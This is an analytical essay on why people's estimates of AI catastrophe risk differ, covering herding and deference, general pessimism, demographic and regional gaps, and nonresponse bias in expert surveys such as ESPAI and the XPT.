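Statisticians use a standard formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth. Suppose that n people's errors all have the same variance σ² and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the group's average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent people would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

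m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to the 59 people in the 2026 summit survey and the 1,580 in the 2024 ESPAI.

| Correlation between errors | 59 people | 1,580 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,580 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

When respondents' estimates have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer. At a correlation of 0.3, surveying 1,500 more people adds about a tenth of an independent opinion.

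Nobody can calculate ρ for catastrophe estimates, because measuring an error requires the true answer, but it is probably well above zero. Both groups in the XPT gave low probabilities to all four of the AI results that later came true, so many forecasters were wrong in the same direction. They need not have copied one another, since people who read the same reports or assume the same rate of progress make the same mistakes. The formula treats every pair of people alike, but colleagues at one organisation probably share more errors than strangers do.

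### The case that safety researchers have herded

Sam Clarke's 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* makes a version of the herding argument. Clarke suspected that few people who state a timeline have formed an independent impression, and that everyone treats everyone else's timeline as independent. If so, all knowledge about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. The post mentions catastrophe estimates as another case where people should be clearer about deference. For these estimates, the argument needs three premises: safety researchers read the same few authors, they adjust their numbers towards those authors' numbers before stating them, and hardly anyone produces an original estimate.

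The premise that researchers read the same material is the easiest to accept, but it doesn't imply that they copy one another. Geologists agree about the age of the Earth because they study the same rocks, and researchers who read the same strong argument should reach more similar views. A commenter on Clarke's post replied that people often accept technical arguments largely because of who is making them, and that the speaker may not pass on the counterarguments. The adversarial collaboration found that the evidence for AI catastrophe can be interpreted in very different ways, so shared reading alone would not be expected to produce close agreement.

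Evidence that people adjust their numbers is mostly anecdotal. Another commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told them AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter traced the claim through a couple of them to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so the dozen opinions were really one. Herding makes agreement less informative, but the original opinion can still be right, as Hassabis's turned out to be about a year later.

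A survey advertised in Clarke's post examined whether there are few original estimates, at least for timelines. In October 2022, 91 readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people to whom they deferred most, second most and third most. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The list is short, as Clarke had feared, but many respondents said they relied on their own judgement. Some may have said so because the community admires independent thinking. The respondents were all volunteers, and the survey did not ask about catastrophe.

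The strongest evidence against the herding argument seems to be how much estimates vary. Everyone in a complete cascade gives the same answer, but the summit attendees' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Yet people who defer to different leaders will also give different estimates. One reader of the 2022 survey's results admitted to being strongly influenced by both Cotra's date of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's expectation of AGI within five to seven years. Cotra's followers and Kokotajlo's followers would form two herds with very different timelines. Clarke had also warned that small circles might converge on similar timelines without good reason.

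Estimates that vary widely can also share an error. The summit estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points. If the correlation between errors were 0.3, that spread would imply a shared error of typically about 16 points, in either direction. Comparing attendees with one another would not reveal it, because it would shift all their answers equally.

Sceptics can herd as well. Many of the superforecasters in the XPT had discussed forecasts with one another for years. If their errors were correlated at 0.3, the 88 of them would count as about three independent opinions, hardly more than the summit's 59 attendees. A group can also unite in ignoring outsiders. One commenter on Clarke's post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of safety researchers who hear the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that current methods can lead to AGI, and respond by expecting AGI sooner. People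 who dismiss everything Yudkowsky writes could make the same mistake in reverse.

Social pressure may even lower stated estimates within the safety community. One respondent to the August 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers remembered feeling uneasy about giving about 65% to risks that they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They also noticed that they gave lower probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon when talking to people whom high ones might put off. Rob Bensinger, who ran the May 2021 survey, thinks people sound like careful scientists when they call a new danger unlikely but worrying, and like cranks when they call it likely. If he is right, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements, but another commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than Bensinger's survey did.

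The herding argument therefore justifies giving less weight to the size of the safety community, but it is no reason to think the community's typical estimate is too high. Someone who accepts the argument should treat the summit median as the view of a few people and discount the superforecasters' median in the same way.

### When to defer

Lewis argues that people should defer far more than they do. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally competent and have discussed all the evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80% sure and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knew only this would average the two and say 60%, and over many such trees he would make smaller errors than if he always sided with either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so Lewis concludes that they should also say 60%. In his view, people should give their own conviction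 no more weight than that of another equally reliable person.

The argument is good for an individual who wants to be accurate, but it is harder to apply to AI risk, because someone has to decide who the experts are. Lewis discusses a question from the early 1940s, whether anyone would soon build a bomb vastly more powerful than existing explosives. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew better. Deferring to the superforecasters in the XPT gives a 0.38% chance of extinction or a similar outcome from AI, deferring to AI researchers gives 10%, and deferring to the staff of AI risk organisations may give 30%. Choosing among these groups requires the kind of judgement about AI that deference was supposed to replace.

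Yudkowsky rejects Lewis's kind of modesty and suspects that it appeals to people partly because of worries about status and self-doubt. Lewis accepts that a community whose members only defer would discover nothing new, so he suggests that each person keep two estimates. They would announce the one they reached by their own reasoning, so that others can combine it with theirs without counting anyone twice, but believe the one that takes account of everyone else's views. Lena would then tell people 3% and privately believe 15%.

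People disagree about which of the two numbers should guide decisions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Independent impressions*, recommends using the adjusted one for research and career choices. A commenter replied that if everyone acted on similar adjusted beliefs, too many people might prepare for the most popular scenario, whereas acting on their own impressions would spread the community's work across scenarios roughly in proportion to its members' opinions. The commenter also suggested not moving far towards people whose arguments seem unconvincing. That would rule out much of Lena's adjustment, since she had read the arguments and still thought 3%.

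Some people already say how much deference would change their estimate. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, another forum post, gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years and adds that deferring to other experts would not lengthen this timeline much. Most public catastrophe estimates come without such a note, so readers can't tell whether they reflect the person's own view or one adjusted toward other experts' views.

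### A test that could settle it

No published survey appears to have asked the same people for both their independent impression and their adjusted catastrophe estimate. A commenter on Bensinger's survey proposed doing so and predicted that the adjusted estimates would be closer together. If they were much closer together and their median was far from that of the independent impressions, deference would explain much of the community's agreement. If the two sets of estimates hardly differed, the second premise of the herding argument would fail.

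Established researchers might find the question hard to answer, since after years in the field they may no longer know what they would have thought on their own. The concept is also imprecise. *Independent impression*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the history of the term, reports that in 2009 the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether someone who has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia, or someone who vaguely remembers doing so long ago, has an independent impression of it.

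An experiment with newcomers would avoid most of this. Researchers could have several hundred people who know little about AI risk read the best arguments on both sides, with all estimates removed, and then give a probability. A random third would then learn that the summit attendees' median was 25%, another third that the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the rest would see no number, before everyone answered again. Someone who starts at 3% and defers as heavily as Lena would move to about 18% in the first group and 1% in the second, while someone who does not defer would stay at 3% in both. Comparing the groups would measure deference directly, and repeating the questions a year later would show whether it lasts. The Harvard event could not separate the effect of the arguments from deference to the speaker, because its audience heard the arguments and learned the speaker's view at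 the same time.

A commenter on Clarke's post proposed a similar study that would vary whether the estimate came from a specialist, an expert in another field or a layperson. As a benchmark for how far people ought to move, the commenter suggested multiplying their own odds by the other person's. By that rule, Lena should lower her estimate from 3% to about 0.5% after hearing a friend's estimate of 15%, because any probability below one half counts as evidence against the claim.

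That rule applies to a friend who began at even odds. If Lena and her friend had both begun at 1% and then studied entirely separate evidence, combining their evidence would raise her estimate to about 35%, higher than either of their own. If they had read the same essays, she would gain no new evidence from her friend's 15% and would learn only that someone she trusts had interpreted them differently.

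## A general tendency towards pessimism

Some people give high probabilities to almost every kind of disaster. If the people who worry most about AI also give unusually high probabilities to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, their AI estimates partly reflect a general pessimism that doesn't depend on what they have learned about AI.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic |
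|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Jonas | 2% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Karim | 20% | 1% | 0.8% |

Sofia's AI estimate is ten times Jonas's, and so are her other two estimates. Both think an AI catastrophe is twice as likely as a nuclear one, so an argument about AI alone probably won't explain their disagreement. Karim agrees with Jonas about everything except AI, so his high AI estimate must come from something he believes about AI.

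### How factor analysis separates the two

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between many answers. Psychologists developed it to explain why pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. A general factor affects all the answers in the same direction. Here it would be a single pessimism score for each person, and each of that person's estimates would equal the score times a weight, plus an amount reflecting their views on that particular risk.

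Suppose pessimism is the only thing that people's estimates of different risks have in common, and each risk has a weight for how strongly its estimates depend on pessimism. Once the estimates are rescaled to have the same spread, the correlation between two risks equals the product of their weights. For example, weights of 0.6 for AI, 0.7 for nuclear war and 0.8 for pandemics would produce correlations of 0.42 between AI and nuclear war, 0.48 between AI and pandemics, and 0.56 between nuclear war and pandemics. The square of a weight is the share of the variation that pessimism accounts for, so in this example pessimism would account for 36% of the variation in AI estimates.

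With only three risks, a single factor can reproduce almost any set of positive correlations, so an analyst needs at least four to test whether one factor is enough. Even a good fit doesn't show what the factor is. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) notes that advances in AI will probably go with greater danger from bioweapons. People may therefore have good reasons to link the two risks, and an analyst could mistake that link for pessimism.

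### Correlations between risks

The XPT is the best available source on this question because every participant estimated several risks. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the forecasts were "highly correlated across topics". On average, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The announcement doesn't include correlation coefficients.

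Clancy provides a rough measure of general pessimism by looking at a danger that has almost nothing to do with AI. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, a natural event such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The third of participants most concerned about AI put the chance at 0.14%, while the least concerned third put it at 0.01%.

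This 14-fold difference suggests a correlation of about 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, if estimates of natural catastrophe vary as much as the XPT's estimates of extinction from AI. The middle 90% of the XPT estimates spanned 5.6 orders of magnitude, which implies a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude if they follow a bell curve. The averages of the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve are 2.2 standard deviations apart, so with a perfect correlation the two groups would have differed by about 3.7 orders of magnitude on natural disasters, compared with the actual 1.15. If estimates of natural catastrophe vary only half as much, the correlation would be about 0.6. At 0.3, people's views of asteroids and volcanoes would account for about a tenth of the variation in their AI estimates.

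The gap between specialists and superforecasters is harder to attribute to general pessimism, because its size varies with the risk. The table gives median probabilities of extinction by 2100. The specialists in the first four rows are experts on the risk listed, and those in the last two come from all fields.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
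| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| All causes together | 1% | 6% | 6 |

If specialists were simply more pessimistic, they should also have given higher estimates for asteroids and volcanoes. That they didn't is consistent with Clancy's result, because his thirds presumably mix specialists with superforecasters, and his question concerns the death of a tenth of humanity. General pessimism may therefore vary among individuals within both groups without explaining why the groups differ.

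Some people give higher estimates than others for one risk and lower estimates for another, which doesn't fit a single pessimism score. A commenter on the institute's announcement compared the XPT results with the estimates of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, in his book *The Precipice*. Ord put the existential risk over a century at about 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. His AI estimate is more than three times the XPT AI experts' estimate of extinction risk, but his nuclear estimate is less than a fifth of the nuclear experts', even though existential risk is a broader category than extinction.

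*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) suggests that the common part is larger among people who know less about AI. It compares how AI experts and registered US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 AI-related scenarios, and looks for groups of ratings with correlations above 0.5. In both samples, ratings were correlated within some themes, such as misuse or geopolitical threats. Voters' likelihood ratings for misuse also tended to correlate with those for political and economic harms, which in turn correlated with those for catastrophes. Experts judged these risks more independently. Voters may be relying on one overall feeling where experts have separate opinions. But all 18 scenarios involve AI, so that feeling could be distrust of AI rather than general pessimism.

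### Temperament, scale habits and fragility

Temperament is the simplest explanation for a general tendency towards pessimism. Anxious people may expect the worst from AI, nuclear weapons and their own medical tests. A commenter on the XPT announcement proposed giving participants a personality test, and predicted that those worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism (the tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions) and on openness to unorthodox ideas. Unlike neuroticism, openness should raise estimates for AI, where the argument is unfamiliar, but not for asteroids.

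People also differ in how they use a probability scale. Another commenter suspected that many people consider extinction from AI possible but extremely unlikely, and give very different numbers for that same opinion. Few people have had practice with such small probabilities. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody yet knows how best to ask about rarer events.

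Finally, beliefs about how fragile civilisation is may affect people's estimates of several risks. Someone who thinks governments coordinate badly and regulation often fails has a reason to worry about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggested testing this by asking people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. People worried about AI may think it came closer than others do.

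The table compares how people with high and low AI catastrophe estimates would answer four questions if only one of these explanations were true.

| Question | Temperament | Scale habits | Belief in fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a large asteroid to hit Earth by 2100? | More likely | More likely | Same |
| If one hits, how likely is it to kill a tenth of humanity? | More likely | More likely, if they think it improbable | More likely |
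| How likely is a single drug to cure most cancers by 2030? | Less likely | More likely | Same |
| How close did the Cold War come to nuclear war? | Closer | Same | Closer |

The XPT's question about natural catastrophes combined the first two of these, so all three explanations fit Clancy's result. Someone could give 0.14% because they expect more eruptions, because they use 0.14% to mean "almost impossible", or because they think harvests and trade would collapse after an eruption that a sturdier civilisation would survive. Separate questions about the event's likelihood and death toll would help distinguish belief in fragility from the other two explanations.

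Membership in the effective altruism community could also produce some of the correlation. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists often encounter the arguments about AI, pandemics and nuclear war together, so a member might raise all three estimates without being anxious or careless with numbers. Measuring the correlation separately among participants who had and had not attended a meetup would show how much of it remains within each group.

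The explanation also determines whether an analyst should remove the common part. One way is to divide each person's AI estimate by their estimate for nuclear war, which gives 2 for Sofia and Jonas and 20 for Karim. If Sofia simply writes larger numbers for everything, the ratio is a better measure of her opinion of AI than her 20% estimate. If she gives high estimates because she believes, perhaps correctly, that civilisation is fragile, dividing discards part of her reason for fearing AI.

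### Which side is biased

Clancy treats the link between fear of AI and fear of natural disasters as a sign of bias. He thinks the specialists are more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters are to be too optimistic. Pessimistic people may be more likely to become specialists, but he sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters also find out when their forecasts are wrong, which should correct a tendency towards optimism. He gives about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right and the specialists wrong, especially about extinction.

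He also relies on the fact that participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure estimated a 0.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the bottom fifth estimated 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. As with the AI estimates, giving unusually high numbers may itself worsen a participant's score.

Clancy's most direct evidence concerns biological attacks rather than AI. In a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out such attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks and the lower ends to 1.23, but apparently only one happened. This is weak evidence of pessimism, because even if the midpoints were right and the attacks independent, there was about a 24% chance of one attack or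 none.

His argument has a gap. He wants to compare specialists with superforecasters, but those two groups gave the same median for natural extinction. The 0.14% and 0.01% figures come from people who worry about AI and people who don't. It is also not obvious that the higher figure is wrong. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 0.14% implies a natural disaster of this size about every 55,000 years, and 0.01% about every 770,000 years. Geologists can date past eruptions, but the dates don't show how many people a similar eruption would kill today.

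Feedback on short-range questions may not correct errors about rare events. The two groups have been about equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions, so there is little sign so far that the more pessimistic group forecasts worse.

### Researchers who expect both extremes

AI researchers differ in more than how pessimistic they are, since many who give high probabilities to terrible outcomes don't give low ones to wonderful outcomes. On the five-outcome question in the 2023 ESPAI, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, whom Grace and colleagues call net optimists, 48.4% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Of the net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

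These percentages imply that most respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were net optimists, who expected HLMI to turn out well on balance. Net optimists made up 68.3% of respondents, so those among them who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were about 33% of all respondents. In total, 57.8% of respondents gave it that much.

Two invented researchers show how this can happen.

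| Outcome for humanity | Ines | Marc |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 40% | 5% |
| On balance good | 15% | 25% |
| Neutral | 5% | 45% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 20% |
| Extremely bad | 25% | 5% |

Ines and Marc are both net optimists, and Ines is slightly more optimistic, yet her probability of an extremely bad outcome is five times Marc's. They disagree mainly about how much HLMI will change the world. The average answers changed in a similar way between 2022 and 2023. The mean probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell slightly, whereas a general rise in optimism would have raised the first and lowered the second.

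The ESPAI results are evidence against gloomy temperament as the main source of high AI estimates, but weaker evidence against the other explanations. A respondent who habitually gives 5% to anything conceivable will put 5% in both extreme boxes, and a form with five boxes encourages people to put something in each. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile can also believe it would flourish if it survived the arrival of HLMI. The survey also doesn't ask about nuclear war or pandemics, so it can't show whether researchers who fear AI fear other catastrophes too.

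## Gender, age, politics and country

In the 2023 ESPAI, AI researchers with first degrees from Asia gave a median extinction estimate of 10%, twice the median for those with degrees from Europe or North America. There is much less evidence on gender, age and politics. Survey teams have mostly compared these traits with timelines or general worries about AI, and the great majority of their respondents are men.

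### Gender

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They defined HLMI as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, an easier standard than ESPAI's. They also asked ESPAI's five-outcome question, and the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. They tested whether personal traits predicted respondents' timelines, but not whether they predicted catastrophe estimates.

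The results come from regression, which estimates how much each trait matters when the others stay the same. The table converts these results into percentages. Its last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

| Group | Compared with | Time until HLMI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and people of other genders | Men | 31% shorter | 59% shorter to 17% longer |
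| First degree in Asia | First degree in North America | 38% shorter | 60% shorter to 2% shorter |
| First degree in Europe | First degree in North America | 19% shorter | 52% shorter to 39% longer |

The estimated gender gap is nearly as large as the gap between Asia and North America, but its uncertainty range includes zero. Men made up 91% of respondents, leaving only about 26 others for the comparison. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take about 110 women and ten times as many men. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results, including the one for Asia, would remain significant after correcting for the number of traits they tested.

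The 2023 ESPAI had far more respondents, but Grace and colleagues do not compare risk answers by gender, and they might not have found a difference if they had. If women made up 9% of the 1,321 people who answered the general question, the same share as in 2019, there were about 120 of them. Individual estimates vary so much that the averages for 120 women and 1,200 men could differ by four percentage points through chance alone. A true gap of less than six points would often go undetected, and six points is large relative to the overall mean of 16.2%.

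The UCL survey included many more women, about 770 of its 4,260 respondents, but it measured worries rather than probabilities. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what worried them most about AI, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias. Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. The team had expected something like this, since feminist sociologists argue that researchers from marginalised groups set different priorities because of their position.

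Whether someone names bias as a worry is weak evidence about their catastrophe estimate. The paper does not list existential risk among the worries on which women and men differed. With this many respondents, a gap of two percentage points would probably have been statistically significant. If the team would have reported such a gap, probably between 1.5% and 5% of women named existential risk, compared with 3.4% of all respondents. Women could therefore still have been much more or much less likely than men to name it.

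The difference over bias may not come from gender, either. The UCL sample included social scientists who study AI as well as people who build it. If the social scientists were more likely to be women and worried more about bias, the survey would show a gender gap even if women and men in the same field gave identical answers. The team compared the two percentages without adjusting for field.

### Age

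Surveys of AI researchers mostly measure career length, not age. The journal version of the 2023 ESPAI results reports that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. This fits the slightly lower estimates among researchers with ten or twenty years in their field.

Years since a first degree indicate age better than years working in AI, because some people enter the field late. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between years since a first degree and timelines, and they did not test for a link with catastrophe estimates.

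Even a clear link between age and estimates could have two explanations. Older researchers might give lower estimates because people grow calmer with age, or because their generation saw earlier predictions about AI fail. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. Today's young researchers should lower their estimates as they get older only if the first is correct.

### Politics and attitudes to technology

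The group comparisons in the 2023 ESPAI preprint and the UCL paper don't include political views. Bao and colleagues measured political ideology in their survey of 2,352 AI scientists, but they compared it with people's views of AI's risks and benefits in general, and someone who sees high risks may not expect extinction.

In the UCL results, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk as their greatest worry. This does not fit well with the idea that estimates follow a general outlook on technology, with enthusiasts for rapid progress giving low numbers and people who distrust technology giving high ones. Wanting fast development and worrying about existential risk may both follow from taking AGI seriously, since a person who expects a very powerful technology can hope for more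 from it and also fear it more.

These results compare groups, though, and different members of a group may account for each one. Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk, and all of them could belong to the minority who wanted slower development. Cross-tabulating the two answers would show whether the same people want fast development and fear extinction.

Support for regulation or safety work is also a poor guide to someone's estimate. In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, while 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. These shares add up to 138%, so at least 38% must hold both views if the people who were asked the safety question resemble the rest. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey described by O'Donovan and colleagues, the 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about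 AI than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

Politics could matter more if parties take opposing positions on AI, because voters often adopt their party's view. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration thought this unlikely in the United States by 2030.

### Where researchers took their first degree

Region is the only trait in this group with published catastrophe estimates. The table shows median answers to the five-outcome question in the 2023 ESPAI, grouped by the region where respondents earned their first degree.

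| Outcome for humanity | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On this question, researchers with first degrees from Asia seemed more hopeful than the others: their median estimates were higher for both good outcomes and lower for the moderately bad one. Yet on the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, their median was twice as high as the other researchers'. The same people answered both kinds of question, so any explanation of the regional gap has to account for both results.

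The gap on the direct questions may be smaller than it looks because so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%. If a quarter of respondents have Asian degrees, a difference of about five percentage points in the share answering 10% or more would be enough to produce medians of 10% and 5%. A much larger difference could also produce the same medians.

"Asia" here refers to where someone studied, which may not be where they work. A researcher who graduated in Beijing and now works in California counts under Asia in ESPAI but under the United States in the UCL survey, which asked for country of work. Survey teams use the first degree as a rough guide to nationality because students often take it in the country where they were born. Zhang and colleagues caution that this method can misclassify up to 20% of people. Such errors tend to hide real differences between nationalities, because each group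 then contains some members of the other.

The link between region and timelines is better established. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. The 2019 survey found the same. Its text gives the gap as 49%, but the correct figure is about 38%, as the team apparently read a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage. In 2023, the gap between Asia and all other regions was 11 years, and the overall forecast was 24 years away. As a proportion, the gap was about 40%, so it seems to have changed little since 2019.

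### Explanations for the regional gap

Earlier timelines can explain little of the gap in extinction estimates, because the direct questions have either no deadline or a distant one. The 2019 survey supports this. Zhang and colleagues scored how good each person expected HLMI to be, from −2 (certain of an extremely bad outcome) to 2 (certain of an extremely good one). People who scored one point higher had timelines only 3% shorter, and the true difference could lie anywhere between 24% shorter and 24% longer. Researchers who expected HLMI soon were therefore not clearly more hopeful or more fearful. But because the score averages good and bad outcomes, it could miss a person who considers both extremes likely.

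People may also differ in how they use numbers. Two researchers who both consider extinction unlikely but possible might, out of habit, write 5% and 10%. Answers to the five-outcome question must add up to 100%, so a person cannot raise all of them. If a habit of writing larger numbers were more common among researchers with Asian degrees, it could raise their answers to the direct questions but leave their median for an extremely bad outcome at 5%, which is the pattern in the survey.

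AI Impacts could use its existing data to test whether a habit of writing large numbers explains why researchers with Asian degrees expect HLMI earlier. Half of its respondents give probabilities of HLMI by fixed years, and the other half give years for fixed probabilities. People with this habit would seem to expect HLMI early in the first format, because they enter high probabilities, and late in the second, because they enter many years. If researchers with Asian degrees expect HLMI earlier in both formats, the habit cannot be the reason. Zhang and colleagues found that the regional gap remained about 39% after they accounted for the format, but they did not compare the gaps in the two formats.

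A second check could use the 2023 ESPAI, in which some respondents rated how likely AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043. The traits included taking actions to gain power and talking like a human expert on most topics. A habit of giving high probabilities should raise the ratings for both, while a specific fear of losing control should raise the rating for gaining power much more than the other.

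Language could also explain the pattern. Someone reading English as a second language might take "disempowerment" in the direct questions to mean something milder, such as heavy dependence on machines, and give it a higher probability. This misreading would not affect the five-outcome question, whose only example of an extremely bad outcome is human extinction. But many researchers with European degrees also read English as a second language, and their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as in North America. Language alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause, unless "disempowerment" is harder to translate into Asian languages than into European ones.

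Public debate about AI differs between countries, and researchers might absorb the views around them. If so, their estimates should depend more on where they live and work now than on where they studied. One could test this by comparing researchers with Asian degrees who work in Asia with those who work in North America. If the emigrants' estimates resembled those of their North American colleagues, local debate or workplace would be a plausible cause. If they resembled those of researchers in Asia, the cause would more likely be something people bring with them, such as their education or how they use numbers. But emigrants are not a random sample of their classmates, so this comparison could mislead.

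The only evidence on country of work is weak. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers in the United Kingdom and the rest on any major issue. Their survey ran in mid-2024, several months after the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, so a strong effect of national debate might have shown up there. But researchers in Britain read much of the same news and many of the same papers as those in the United States, and the survey did not collect probability estimates.

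The regional gap could also come from who publishes at the conferences that ESPAI samples. Researchers in Asia who publish mainly in other venues never receive an invitation, and those who publish at the big international conferences may not be typical of researchers in their own countries. This could affect the extinction estimates, but the list of venues cannot be the main reason for the gap in timelines, because that gap appeared both before and after AI Impacts added four venues in 2023.

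Differences in who replies add to the uncertainty. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of the 84 who replied, 14% had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not. The difference was no longer significant after the team controlled for other traits. But if researchers with Asian degrees are harder to reach and only the more worried ones reply, their median of 10% would be too high for the whole group.

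A single figure for Asia also combines countries with very different universities, governments and AI industries. The UCL survey had about 300 respondents who worked in China, 8% of those who gave a country, and about 940 in the United States. If people in China named existential risk as their greatest worry at the average rate of 3.4%, about ten of them would have done so. A rate twice as high would probably stand out against the American one, but a smaller difference would not. The paper does not compare the two countries, and the questionnaire was offered only in English to people who had published in English. Studying researchers in China who work mainly in Chinese would require a separate survey, with the catastrophe question translated into Chinese and then independently back into English to check that its meaning had not changed.

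## Who answers the surveys

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the 2023 ESPAI did not respond, and neither did about 90% of those it invited in 2024. If they would have answered differently from those who did respond, the results have nonresponse bias. This bias can shift summary figures such as the mean catastrophe estimate, and can create or hide correlations between the estimate and traits such as seniority.

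### How silence changes an average

The mean for everyone invited is an average of two means, one for the people who replied and one for those who didn't, weighted by the size of each group. In 2023, 15% replied, and their mean answer to the general question was 16.2%. If the silent 85% would have averaged 8%, the mean for everyone is

0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 8% = 9.2%

The survey would then have overstated the mean by 7 percentage points. The error equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' means, here 0.85 × 8.2.

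| Mean the silent 85% would have given | Mean for everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 4% | 5.8% |
| 8% | 9.2% |
| 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 20% | 19.4% |

A low response rate does not bias a survey's results if nonrespondents hold similar views to respondents. Raising the rate can even increase the error. If AI Impacts had raised its response rate from 15% to 20% by recruiting only safety researchers with a mean estimate of 40%, the reported mean would have risen to 22% even though no one's estimate had changed.

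A change in who replies can also look like a change in opinion. Between 2023 and 2024 the mean estimate rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, while the response rate fell from 14% to 10% of the addresses on the list. (The usual figure of 15% for 2023 leaves out emails that bounced.) If the extra people who would have replied at the 2023 rate had a mean estimate of about 11%, their absence would account for the whole rise.

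### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach assumes nothing about the people who did not reply. In 2024, 10% replied, and 51% of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. If none of the nonrespondents would have said so, the true share is 0.10 × 51%, or about 5%. If all of them would have, it is 5% plus the 90% who did not reply, or about 95%. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents answered 25% or more, and the same method puts the true share between 3% and 93%. The method cannot limit the median, because nonrespondents are a majority and could place it anywhere from 0% to 100%.

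These bounds are correct, but the true share is probably not near either end. For it to be 5%, every worried researcher on the list must have replied, along with only one in twenty of the others. An invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress" is very unlikely to have produced such a large difference in response rates. Many people also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their opinions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face says she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

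A better guess depends on how much more likely worried researchers are to reply than others. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the 2023 results. If worried people were three times as likely to reply, he wrote, the 40% of respondents who gave estimates of 10% or more would correspond to about 20% of all researchers. The table applies the same reasoning to the 51% from 2024.

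| Worried researchers' chance of replying, compared with others | True share at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 68% |
| Equal | 51% |
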